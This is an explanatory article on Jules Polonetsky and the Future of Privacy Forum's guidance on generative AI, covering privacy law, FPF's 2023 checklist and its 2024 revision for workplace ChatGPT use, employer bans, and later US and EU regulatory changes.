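# Jules Polonetsky and the Future of Privacy Forum on generative AI: company policies, training data and personal data in language models

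## Polonetsky's first response to ChatGPT, spring 2023

Jules Polonetsky is an American lawyer and the chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington non-profit that advises companies and policymakers on data protection. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of that advice has concerned generative AI, software that produces new text, images, code or other content from patterns in its training data. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Anyone with a web browser could use it, including employees whose companies had no rules for it yet.

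Polonetsky discussed ChatGPT's consequences for privacy on a podcast that the privacy consultancy Red Clover Advisors (2023) released on 27 April 2023. Several of his arguments go back to jobs he held long before LLMs.

### From consumer protection to privacy

Polonetsky practised law in New York from 1989 to 1990 and then worked for Congressman Charles Schumer, according to *Jules Polonetsky, CIPP/US*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). He later won a seat in the New York state legislature and became New York City's consumer affairs commissioner.

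On the podcast, whose transcript Red Clover Advisors also published, he told a story from his first day as commissioner. The mayor had passed on complaints about Circuit City, an electronics chain that charged customers 20 per cent to take back a big-screen television. City inspectors found that buyers learned of the fee from the receipt, after paying, and the city made the chain refund it. Polonetsky understood the reason for the fee only years later, after he had worked in industry. People were buying the sets for Super Bowl parties and returning them afterwards. He still thinks the city was right, because buyers need the full terms before they agree to a deal. But the company also had a real problem, and a regulator who knew about it could have written a better rule.

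He brought this outlook to DoubleClick, an online advertising company that was in trouble over its use of cookies to track people across websites. It hired him as chief privacy officer in the early 2000s, and he later held the same post at AOL.

### The Future of Privacy Forum and its money

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded FPF in 2008. Polonetsky describes three FPF activities, only one of which is very visible to outsiders. First, FPF brings together ten to twenty privacy staff from different companies to discuss problems privately, such as a new state law that nobody yet knows how to comply with. Second, those discussions often lead to written best practices, codes or training material, on which FPF also consults academics, civil society groups and regulators. Third, FPF staff tell policymakers which proposals would work and which would leave compliance departments unsure what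 to do. He says they represent nobody in that third role. The private work is extensive, with 75 peer-to-peer meetings and 92 member calls in one year for more than 220 member organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

Most of the Future of Privacy Forum's money comes from its members. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) listed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung Electronics among its corporate supporters, alongside foundations such as Gates and Sloan. Its draft accounts for 2021 show income of $9.9 million, including $7.3 million from membership and contributions and $2.5 million from grants and special projects. A seat on its advisory board costs $35,000, according to its membership page. Companies that give $100,000 or more can consult its staff on internal programmes and product reviews.

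FPF has faced criticism of this arrangement since it was founded. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, mocked the launch as a corporate attempt to get ahead of stricter rules, and Mark (2008), in *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack*, pointed out that AT&T was paying for it. The most detailed criticism came later, from Feathers and Ng (2022), two reporters at the non-profit newsroom The Markup. In *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, they reported that the sponsor of Virginia's privacy law had relied on FPF for "neutral answering of questions" while drafting it. An Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. FPF's senior counsel, Stacey Gray, later sat on the ten-member committee that advised on implementing the law, which had no member from a consumer or privacy group. Feathers and Ng also found that technology companies made up more than 75 per cent of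 FPF's listed funders, and that two donors, whom FPF did not name, had supplied 66 per cent of its grant and contribution revenue in 2020.

FPF replied that large technology companies provide only a small percentage of its funding, that donors do not set its policy agenda, and that it supports strong comprehensive privacy legislation. Its figure is compatible with its critics' figure, because FPF measured a share of dollars and the critics counted names. Google and Facebook each gave $25,000 in 2018, an FPF spokesman told Stoller (2019) in *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups*. Together, they gave about 1.3 per cent of the $3.8 million in revenue recorded for that year in ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, a collection of FPF's tax filings under its legal name.

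On the 2018 numbers, at least, FPF seems able to survive the departure of any single technology company. That answers a charge of capture by Google or Facebook, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that an organisation funded by corporate memberships will avoid positions most of its members would strongly oppose. Stoller noted that FPF, like Google and Facebook, wanted a federal privacy law that would override state laws. But Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said in The Register's *Big Tech loves talking up privacy* (2022) that it was inaccurate to treat Gray's views as those of big technology companies.

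In April 2025 the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) wrote to Polonetsky to ask how FPF had used federal grants and to question its support for President Biden's now-rescinded executive order on AI.

### How an LLM works, and what the law asks

To train an LLM, a developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the surgeon works in a", it might give "hospital" 60 per cent and "bakery" almost zero. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection. ChatGPT's collection included 300 billion words from the web, such as social media profiles,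 blog posts and product reviews, according to an expert whom Bryant interviewed for the IAPP in early 2023 in *Generative AI*. Developers then usually train the model further on examples and human ratings, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them.

When a person types a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This process doesn't look up the answer, which is why the ChatGPT of early 2023 could write fluent sentences that were false. The prompt also goes to the provider's servers, and one lawyer told Bryant that OpenAI's policy at the time let the company use such data to improve its service.

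Personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person, can reach a language model through its training text and through prompts. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or "legitimate interest", before it handles such data. Relying on legitimate interest requires the company to weigh its purpose against the rights of the people concerned. The company must also tell people what it is doing, keep to the purposes it has stated, keep the data accurate and secure, and respond when someone asks to see, correct or delete their data.

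US state laws mostly let a company collect data if it gives notice, and residents may then object to some uses. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents see what kinds of data a company collects about them, request deletion and forbid its sale, as The Intercept (2019) summarised it. Colorado goes further by requiring consent for sensitive data, and it does not accept consent obtained through manipulative design. Kaminski told The Register that states after California had tended to copy a Washington state bill that never passed. That bill put more weight on companies' internal duties, including data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose needs) and impact assessments (documented reviews of the risks a use of data poses to people and of the measures against them). State laws generally exempt publicly available information. The GDPR has no such general exemption,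 so text from the open web raises harder questions in Europe.

Lawyers were already asking those questions in early 2023. Bryant quotes one who wondered whether training requires consent or whether legitimate interest is enough, and how a developer could give real notice to everyone whose data is in the training text.

### Samsung and Italy

Two events that spring turned these into practical problems for companies. In March 2023, engineers in Samsung's semiconductor division pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to find and fix faults, within weeks of being allowed to use it. Korean newspapers reported the lapses, and by early May Samsung had banned generative AI tools from company devices. The code had reached another company's servers through employees' ordinary work rather than an attack. Source code is usually a trade secret, not personal data, but an employee could paste in a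 customer list just as easily. FPF published its checklist for employers in July.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR, announced a temporary order against OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

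### The podcast of 27 April 2023

Polonetsky was less alarmed by ChatGPT's mistakes than one might expect of someone in his position. For years, he said, privacy staff had struggled to persuade colleagues that a system could be biased even when it ran on the company's own customer data, because business people assumed that more data meant more accuracy. Anyone could try ChatGPT and see its errors, so executives no longer needed convincing. Its otherwise decent biography of Polonetsky, for example, gave the wrong college and law school.

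He based this observation on practice and offered no survey or case to support it. One of the podcast's hosts, the lawyer Justin Daniels, doubted that people were still good at recognising false information, and cited Samsung as a company whose staff had used the tool without thinking it through. The lesson also works only while the errors are easy to see. An executive who caught ChatGPT inventing a degree in 2023 learned to distrust it on biographies, but learned little about a recruitment tool that ranks one group of applicants slightly too low, because no single answer from such a tool looks wrong.

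Polonetsky based his view of the regulators on a comparison with Uber. As a young state legislator, he had held a poorly attended fundraiser in Albany. One guest represented New York's taxis, each of which was a separate company for liability purposes, and was counting out a pile of cheques, each for the legal maximum. Polonetsky concluded that no business could defy the taxi rules and survive. When Uber arrived, regulators tried to stop it by seizing vehicles and barring airport pick-ups, but they lost because people wanted the service. He expected similar pressure over ChatGPT, especially in Europe, where governments had hoped to lead on trustworthy AI and did not want to miss another wave of American technology. He thought Italy was already giving OpenAI a way to return.

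But he did not give companies permission to behave as Uber had. He said that a new technology that does not fit the law is the company's problem, and that the GDPR and the state laws apply to LLMs as they do to anything else. He conceded that the legal analysis would be hard and that compliance would probably take a lot of technical work. Other privacy lawyers were saying much the same; one told Bryant that generative AI, however new and flashy, did not change existing obligations. Still, Polonetsky's two positions are in some tension. If popular products do lead regulators to soften the rules, a company that waits may do better than one that complies at once, and he did not say why it should not wait.

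Polonetsky was more hopeful than usual about Congress. Schumer, his old boss, was now Senate majority leader and had promised to regulate AI, and Polonetsky could not see how anyone would do that without writing a good deal of data protection law. A House privacy bill already had some support in both parties, though Senator Maria Cantwell opposed it, and Schumer's involvement might help it advance. Polonetsky called this the best chance available but said the text still needed a lot of work.

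### How the forecasts have held up

Polonetsky was soon proved right about Italy, where ChatGPT returned on 28 April 2023, the day after the podcast came out. By then OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a form Europeans could use to object to their data being used for training.

It is less clear whether this bears out the Uber comparison. Public demand may well have hurried the authority, and Polonetsky reported a large reaction to the order in Italy and beyond. But the order ended after OpenAI made changes that the authority demanded, which is also how ordinary enforcement ends. The legal position differs too, because a city can rewrite its taxi rules but a data protection authority cannot amend the statute it applies. ChatGPT stayed on the market, as Polonetsky had expected, but the Italian authority continued to pursue OpenAI and fined it €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI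 said it would appeal.

The hope for a federal privacy law has fared worse. Schumer held a series of closed forums on AI in late 2023 and published a policy roadmap with three other senators in May 2024, but no comprehensive privacy law followed. A separate bill, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, never got out of committee, even though Cantwell co-wrote it. Polonetsky was right that AI and privacy law would become hard to separate, but putting AI on the agenda did not settle two old disputes that Stoller had identified in 2019: whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue. The Future of Privacy Forum described the country as entering 2026 with no comprehensive federal privacy law.

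States continued to legislate without Congress. Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Rhode Island passed comprehensive privacy laws in 2024, and in May of that year Colorado became the first state to enact a comprehensive AI law. In 2025 no state passed a new comprehensive privacy law, but nine amended existing ones, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that regulators increased enforcement.

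## The July 2023 checklist for employee use

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Generative AI for Organizational Use: Internal Policy Checklist*, released on 13 July 2023, was meant to help companies write rules for staff use of ChatGPT. Its author, Amber Ezzell, was FPF's AI policy counsel at the time. According to her staff profile, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Amber Ezzell*, she led the organisation's work on workplace privacy and had earlier clerked for a judge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The checklist deals with the practical side of the compliance work Polonetsky had predicted on the podcast in April, though his name is not on it.

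### How FPF made it

FPF began by asking organisations what they were already doing. Ezzell reports that it consulted more than 30 experts in law, technology and policy, but FPF's announcement, *FPF Releases Generative AI Internal Policy Checklist*, refers to experts from more than 30 companies and organisations, which could mean a larger group. Some organisations had banned the tools unless an employee got approval first, some allowed them with restrictions, and some had no policy yet. FPF did not publish the number in each group.

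Given that spread, Ezzell wrote a list of decisions for a company to make rather than a model policy that any company could adopt. The list is mainly for American employers and covers contractors and interns as well as regular staff. She called it a starting point and a "living document", and FPF revised it in June 2024.

### The four parts

The checklist's most specific part covers existing law and data security. Before staff use a tool, the people responsible for procurement or risk should agree on criteria for approving it. The same applies when a supplier adds generative features to software the company already has. Reviewers should look at the data behind a tool's outputs, since some tools carry more risk than others. They should also consider whether to tell the public or the people affected that the company is using the tool.

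The checklist next covers vendor contracts. Some state laws treat certain transfers of personal data to another company as a "sale" or "sharing", so the employer must either include the contract terms those laws prescribe or qualify for an exception. If a transfer counts as a sale, the employer must notify consumers and honour their "Do Not Sell" requests. The vendor must also be able to help when someone asks to see or delete their data.

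Ezzell says employees should avoid entering sensitive or confidential information in prompts, or asking the tool to produce it, unless the data stays on local machines or is under "appropriate controls". The rule covers trade secrets and data about customers, employees and competitors. She asks for special care with data about children and education, and with workplace data that could lead to claims of discrimination or harassment.

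Ezzell wants companies to read each tool's terms of use and privacy policy, then tell employees plainly which tools the company recommends or discourages. Employees, including developers who build on the models, should be trained on bias, inaccuracy, security, intellectual property and data minimisation. Companies should regularly remind staff of the legal limits on profiling and automated decisions, and name someone to follow changes in law and technology and answer questions.

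The third part concerns disclosure and records. Employees should use only approved tools, and the company should decide whether they sign up with a work email address and when they must disclose that AI wrote all or part of their work. Ezzell suggests an easy system for recording business use, such as one company's requirement that employees download and keep their prompts and transcripts. Such records would help an employer find out later what information had left the company. But they create a second copy of any personal data in the prompts, which is in tension with the data minimisation that Ezzell wants companies to teach. She does not say how long to keep the records.

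In the last part, on outputs, Ezzell makes individuals responsible for what they produce, with or without AI. Companies should remind them that outputs can be wrong, out of date or biased, and encourage them to check. She considers checking particularly important for documents that someone must legally certify as accurate, such as court filings and financial reports. Someone should also test generated code for security holes. Where intellectual property is in doubt, the company may tell staff not to use the output, and it should decide whether to compensate people whose work was a source for the output. An ordinary employer would probably struggle to compensate them, because an LLM's answer does not normally come with a record of the works that shaped it.

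### The minimum for a company in a hurry

Ezzell recognised that many companies would find staff already using these tools before anyone had designed a training programme. At a minimum, she advises these companies to form a joint team from privacy, legal, human resources and other departments to find out how and why employees want to use generative AI. The team should then give everyone a list of acceptable and prohibited uses, a contact for any use the list does not cover, and a timeline for more detailed rules.

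This minimum checklist may be the most useful passage in the document. A small team could complete it in a week or two, and the contact point makes up for its inevitable gaps, provided the contact answers quickly. An employee with a letter due that afternoon will not wait days for permission. The checklist omits reading the vendor's terms, which seems essential. If the team skips that step, it could approve a use before anyone knows what the provider does with prompts.

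### A letter about a named worker

Suppose a manager asks an HR employee to write to Paul Novak, a night-shift supervisor, warning him that he has missed four reporting deadlines since returning from medical leave. The HR employee wants ChatGPT to draft the letter.

If the HR employee's company has not approved ChatGPT, she can't use it. If it has, the rule on prompts still applies. Ezzell's example of a sensible policy restricts or prohibits HR staff from entering employees' names, addresses or social security numbers into ChatGPT. So she leaves out Novak's name and asks for a letter to a night-shift supervisor, recently back from medical leave, who has missed four deadlines.

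That is probably not enough. In *Data protection issues for employers to consider when using generative AI*, an article for the IAPP, Argento (2023) warned that removing names and identification numbers does not necessarily make data anonymous in law. California, for example, also requires the business to have a contract that bars the recipient from re-identifying anyone. And if the company has only one night-shift supervisor, the prompt still describes Novak. The HR employee would do better to ask for a letter to someone who has missed several deadlines, then fill in the details herself. This will save her less time, but it keeps his medical leave out of the prompt, and the leave probably doesn't belong in the letter either.

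Alternatively, the company could buy a service whose contract limits what the provider may do with prompts, and let her enter the full facts. Ezzell's exception for "appropriate controls" seems to allow this, but she does not define the phrase. Deletion could still be difficult. Ezzell wants vendors to support deletion requests, but Argento notes that if the provider has used Novak's data to train or adjust a model, it may be impossible to remove.

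The HR employee should have learned all this in training before the manager's request arrived. She should also have learned the difference between asking for a draft and asking whether Novak's record justifies a warning, because the second request could trigger the limits on automated decisions. She then uses the account the company prescribes and saves the transcript if the company requires it. Ezzell leaves the company to decide whether she must tell her manager, or Novak, that ChatGPT wrote the first draft.

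The HR employee then has to check the disciplinary letter. ChatGPT may have added a phrase such as "as we discussed in March", because letters of this kind often contain one. If no such meeting took place, the statement is false, and Ezzell's rule makes her responsible for it. She would catch the mistake by comparing each fact with Novak's file. Bias would show only across many letters, and Ezzell assigns no one in particular to compare them. Intellectual property matters little here, and there is no code to test.

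For this letter, Ezzell settles what to keep out of an ordinary ChatGPT prompt and who is responsible for the text. The employer still has to decide whether to use AI in disciplinary matters at all, which contract is good enough, and what to tell Novak.

### Whether to ban the tools

Ezzell writes that companies should not typically ban use by job title, although forbidding HR staff to use ChatGPT would spare an employer most of these decisions. She recommends telling employees what they can and cannot do with the tools in their own jobs. She gives little argument for this beyond the creative uses that employees will find. A stronger reason is that the risk depends on the data and the task. An HR employee can get help with a job advertisement without revealing personal information, while a salesperson not covered by the ban may have the whole customer list.

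Still, banning generative AI in particular departments has merits that Ezzell does not discuss. An IT team can enforce the ban by blocking a website for certain accounts, whereas a rule about data depends on busy people recognising personal data every time they type. A mistake is also likely to do the most harm in HR, whose data Argento considers the most sensitive that most companies handle.

Ezzell objects to bans by job title but does not argue against a company-wide ban. She would restrict employees to approved tools, so a company that had approved none could follow the checklist and still bar everyone from using ChatGPT.

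Several large companies had done roughly that by the spring of 2023. Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (2023) also listed Verizon, Northrop Grumman and Bank of America. Verizon feared "losing control of customer information, source code and more" (Tsui, *The companies now banning their workers from using ChatGPT*, 2023). Some of these bans were less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs had blocked ChatGPT through standard controls on outside software, and JPMorgan Chase left open the possibility of using it later. Amazon and the Australian arm of PwC let staff use ChatGPT but told them not to give it confidential information, which is closer to Ezzell's approach.

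The best figures from that period come from Cisco's *Privacy as an Enabler of Customer Trust* (2024). In the summer of 2023, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, surveyed 2,600 security and privacy professionals in 12 countries without telling them who was running the survey.

| Control on generative AI | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Limits on what data employees may enter | 63% |
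| Limits on which tools they may use | 61% |
| Data verification requirements | 36% |
| Complete ban, at least for the time being | 27% |

Almost every organisation had at least one of these controls, and many had several. Yet 45 per cent of the respondents, who work in data protection, said they had entered employees' names or information into a generative AI tool, and 38 per cent said they had entered customers' names or information. Some may have been using approved tools under a suitable contract, so the figures do not show how many broke a rule.

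The case for a company-wide ban was strongest in the first half of 2023. A company cannot reliably retrieve a customer list once an employee has sent it to a provider, and ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version that excludes customers' data from training by default, did not launch until August. Banks had another reason for caution because US regulators had recently imposed more than $2 billion in fines over staff use of unauthorised messaging apps. A ban gave a company time to vet a tool or build its own, as Samsung and Goldman Sachs were doing.

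A short ban may not have reduced productivity much either. Italy's order against OpenAI let researchers compare programmers there with programmers elsewhere. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data from the code-sharing site GitHub, found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. One estimate in *Beyond Code* (2025) is an immediate 8.7 per cent fall in productivity. Both studies cover only programmers over a short period, so they are weak evidence of how much productivity an HR department would lose over a year.

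The main argument against a ban is that people get round it. The GitHub study found tentative evidence that Italians had turned to virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. A company ban is even easier to get round, because employees can use their own phones. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose employers prohibited generative AI, and some admitted using it secretly. Three participants described using it on their own laptops. These workers had more to lose from a ban than most, because they relied on the tools to keep pace at work. Secret use is a risk for the employer, which cannot see the prompts and has no contract with the provider that receives them.

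Employers have since moved away from bans. Cisco's *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026), based on more than 5,200 respondents in September 2025, reports that outright bans fell from 28 per cent to 7 per cent in a year. Cisco's chart label also mentions limits on data entry, so the figures may not measure bans alone. Cisco's explanation is that blanket bans were hard to enforce and did not fit the way people worked. Better business versions of the tools could also explain much of the fall. On this evidence, a temporary ban was a reasonable choice for a company with no vetted tool in July 2023, but it needed an end date and an approved alternative.

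### What the consultation could not show

Talking to 30 practitioners is a good way to learn what problems companies are having and which rules they think they can manage. The question of whether to sign up with a work email address, for instance, seems to have come from experience. The consultation was also quick, which mattered when some organisations had no policy.

The checklist could not show whether its advice works. ChatGPT was less than eight months old, so nobody had much experience to report, and Ezzell gives no count of leaks or errors before and after a company adopted any of these measures. She does not name the experts or say how many supported each recommendation. She describes them as business leaders and specialists, who are more likely to write such policies than to have to follow them under deadline pressure.

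Later surveys of employees suggest that this last point matters. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, from about early 2024, of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. More than half said that their organisation had no policy on generative AI, or none they knew of. Respondents also judged eleven true-or-false statements about how ChatGPT handles data. Those whose organisations had a policy did slightly better, but averaged less than 40 per cent, with "unsure" counted as wrong. Across the whole sample, 90 per cent wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise their personal information.

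Nirschl and colleagues acknowledge that organisations already alert to privacy may both write policies and employ better-informed people, so the policies may not have caused even this small difference. They also found that people with policies used ChatGPT for more kinds of work, and concluded that policies do not restrict use. The survey poorly supports that conclusion because it left out anyone whose employer's policy had stopped them using ChatGPT. Patterns of use were much the same under rules about who may use the tools and rules about how to use them. This gives little support to Ezzell's preference for rules about how to use them, though the survey did not measure leaks, which are the better test.

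Her advice on checking outputs faces a similar problem. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews on a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which most employees admitted that they do not check AI's results before using them at work. A reminder may not change that if employees use the tool to save time, and some may never see the reminder. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) found that 41 of 65 respondents in one software organisation knew of no AI policy and another 18 were unclear about its details. The study did not establish whether the organisation had a policy.

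## The June 2024 revision and how it holds up in 2026

FPF revised the checklist eleven months after publishing it and renamed it *Generative AI for Organizational Use: Internal Policy Considerations*. Ezzell worked on the new text with Daniel Berrick, another FPF policy counsel, and Lael Bellamy, a senior fellow. They cite the 2023 consultation again and do not describe a new one. FPF's announcement, *Newly Updated Guidance*, emphasises the additions on enforcement, high-risk uses and continuing duties, but the authors also rewrote several of the original rules, mostly without drawing attention to the changes.

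### The rules that changed

| Subject | July 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data in prompts | Avoid, unless the data stays on local machines or under "appropriate controls" | Avoid where the tool's terms leave its protection unclear; personal data and intellectual property now named |
| Confidential data in outputs | Do not request it, with the same exceptions | Do not request it |
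| Disclosing AI use | Company decides when | Company should require it |
| Bans by job title | Typically a mistake | Not mentioned; publish approved and prohibited uses, and let staff propose new ones |
| Paying rights holders | Company decides whether and when | No mention of payment |
| Profiling and automated decisions | Regular reminders to staff | A governance programme |

The new test for prompts is easier to apply. A lawyer can read a tool's terms once and give everyone the answer, whereas Ezzell had never defined "appropriate controls". Read literally, though, the new rule covers only unclear terms, so it would let customers share data with a provider that clearly states it trains on their prompts. The intended rule must be that the terms should clearly protect the data. The test also works less well than the 2023 exception for a model run on the company's own computers, because no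 provider receives the prompt and the model's licence may not mention confidentiality.

The rule on outputs became stricter, perhaps by accident. If the HR employee writing to Paul Novak, the night-shift supervisor, has a tool whose terms protect personal data, the revision allows her to enter his name and his missed deadlines. But it prohibits her from asking any tool for a letter that repeats them, because the letter would contain confidential information about an employee. A company that adopts the text should restore the exception.

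She must also disclose that AI wrote the draft, though the authors do not say whether she should tell her manager, Novak or both. The duty covers work that AI produced "in whole or part", which could include one sentence suggested by a word processor. The authors dropped the 2023 example of saving prompts and transcripts, so an employer following the new text may have less evidence of who used which AI tools.

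The lists of approved and prohibited uses improve on the old warning about job titles because the HR employee can see what she may do. She can take a task that nobody foresaw to the review process. The authors now also want companies to approve each tool for particular purposes, so approval for job advertisements would no longer imply approval for disciplinary letters.

The passage on compensation seems to contain an editing mistake. A company should still decide "whether, to what extent, and in what situations", but the sentence ends before saying what the company might do. Employers lose little, since the original advice was hardly practical.

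In the 2024 summary, FPF wanted systems that verify outputs, whereas in 2023 it wanted systems that remind employees to verify them. This change could have mattered more, but the detailed rules still only encourage employees to check, and FPF doesn't describe a system that would verify outputs.

### Disgorgement and the iTutorGroup settlement

Algorithmic disgorgement is a regulator's order to delete models or algorithms built from data that was unlawfully obtained or used. Ezzell and her colleagues suggest that companies use the threat of it to encourage compliance. Their example is Avast, a security software company that promised to block online tracking but sold its users' browsing data through its subsidiary Jumpshot. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced an order requiring Avast to pay $16.5 million and stop selling browsing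 data for advertising. Avast also had to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it.

The threat of deletion is serious for a company that adjusts a model using customer records it had no right to use that way, because it could lose the model and whatever it built on top of it. The threat is much less serious for a company whose staff draft letters in ChatGPT, since it has no model to delete.

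The Avast order became final in June 2024 and still stands. It is less clear whether the FTC wants many new AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. In *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, Hahn and Alva (2026) nevertheless treat older FTC orders as useful guides to deploying AI, including one that requires the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to test high-risk systems before use.

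The iTutorGroup case is closer to an employer's daily work. The company hired tutors to teach English online, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 and agreed to training, monitoring and record-keeping requirements. The revision dates the EEOC's action to 2023, but the agency sued in 2022 and settled in 2023. Software can apply an age cut-off without AI, so the case gives little indication of how a court would treat an LLM that ranks applicants.

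Age discrimination remains illegal, but federal enforcement has narrowed. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group. An explicit age limit would still be an obvious target for enforcement. The EEOC is now less likely to act against an employer whose tool ranks older applicants slightly too low without anyone intending it, though applicants can still sue.

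### The EU AI Act and Colorado's repealed law

Ezzell and her colleagues also advise companies to check whether a use is high-risk or prohibited under the EU AI Act. In employment, the high-risk category includes tools for selecting applicants, deciding promotions and monitoring workers. The duties for these high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

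The July amendment did not delay the prohibitions, which already cover most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. It also adds a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent. An employer with staff in Europe therefore still needs the check FPF recommends, but has more time to act on a high-risk result.

Colorado's law has changed far more. The revision cited the state's 2024 AI Act to support its point that impact assessments are a continuing duty. The act would have required companies using high-risk systems to complete an assessment every year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. Legislators first set the act to take effect in February 2026, then delayed it until June. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original act never took effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explained.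 The replacement drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). They apply when an automated tool materially influences a decision about someone's job, housing, credit or another listed matter. Employees and job applicants count as consumers under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

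If Novak worked in Colorado, the draft warning letter would probably fall outside the law, which exempts tools that a person uses solely to draft or summarise material for human review. The law would apply if his manager asked an AI tool whether to dismiss him and gave its answer real weight. The company would then have to give notice before using the tool and, if it dismissed him, explain the tool's role within 30 days. He could ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. The company would also have to keep relevant records for at least three years, a more definite instruction than either version of FPF's guidance gives.

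Vendor contracts also need review, because a clause that indemnifies a company for its own discriminatory use of such a tool is void, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

Companies still have reasons to repeat assessments despite Colorado's retreat. The GDPR requires them for high-risk processing of personal data, and California regulations in force since January 2026 require a risk assessment when a business uses automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. A company that changes its model or gives it new data also has a practical reason to reassess it.

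FPF's own research suggests that the hard part is doing the assessment well. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes how companies start an assessment, gather information about the model and system, weigh risks and benefits, and then choose and test safeguards. The work involved more than 60 companies, according to Altiorem's summary, *AI governance behind the scenes*. The main difficulties it lists are that companies depend on vendors for information and struggle to tell whether a safeguard has worked. Dependence on vendors could make the assessment useless for an employer that buys its AI from someone else. The programme for the IAPP's *AI Governance Global North America 2025* (2025) still listed how often to repeat an assessment, and what should trigger one, as open questions for a panel drawing on FPF's work.

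### Overriding an accurate output

In the most debatable addition, Ezzell and her colleagues write that public policy considerations, such as avoiding bias and toxicity, may override an output "notwithstanding the output's accuracy", but they give no example.

Suppose a recruitment tool predicts which applicants will stay for two years and marks down people with gaps in their employment. The prediction may be right on average, but many gaps follow childbirth or illness, so a recruiter who relies on the score could exclude women and disabled people. Under the advice, she would disregard the score. iTutorGroup is a simpler case because nobody had to show that its software got the applicants' ages wrong.

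However, removing true information can mislead the people who rely on it. An investigator reading an AI summary of a harassment complaint needs to know which slur the complainant heard. If an analysis finds that women in one department earn 9 per cent less than men, an employee who deletes the finding as "biased" hides the discrimination the policy is meant to prevent. "Public policy" is also so vague that a manager could use it to discard almost any awkward result, and the authors do not say who decides.

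The advice works better if companies apply it to decisions and leave the facts in the report. Employment law already forbids acting on some accurate information, such as an applicant's age. Colorado's new law is also more precise about who may override a decision. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Employers anywhere could adopt that definition to guard against both accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones for no reason.

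### What the authors left out, and Polonetsky's advice

Ezzell and her colleagues say they do not cover continuous monitoring and testing, notice and consent, or how executives oversee AI use and take problems to the board. They also exclude the legal issues of developing and training models, an omission that matters little to a company that only buys drafting tools. The lack of advice on monitoring is more serious, because nearly every rule in the document depends on employees following it without supervision.

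Polonetsky discussed the pressure on the people responsible for oversight in *Future of Privacy Forum CEO Jules Polonetsky on 'exciting but risky' road*, an interview the consultancy Protiviti released in October 2024. Protiviti also published the transcript on a page headed *Former Apple, Google CPOs talk tech, data, AI and privacy's evolution*. The interviewer, Protiviti's Tom Moore, sits on FPF's board and did not press him much.

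Polonetsky said leading companies had held generative AI back because it was unreliable and might discriminate. Then "the dam burst", and even conservative organisations began using it for important work such as dealing with customers. Privacy officers, who were used to giving measured advice before a launch, now faced products "purchased from vendors who've purchased from vendors". This problem is harder than the revision's advice on vendors suggests, because an employer may have no contract with the company whose model processes its data.

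His main advice was that privacy staff should spend less time on data protection law and more time learning how their company and its sector use data. He argued that they already know how to read a new statute.

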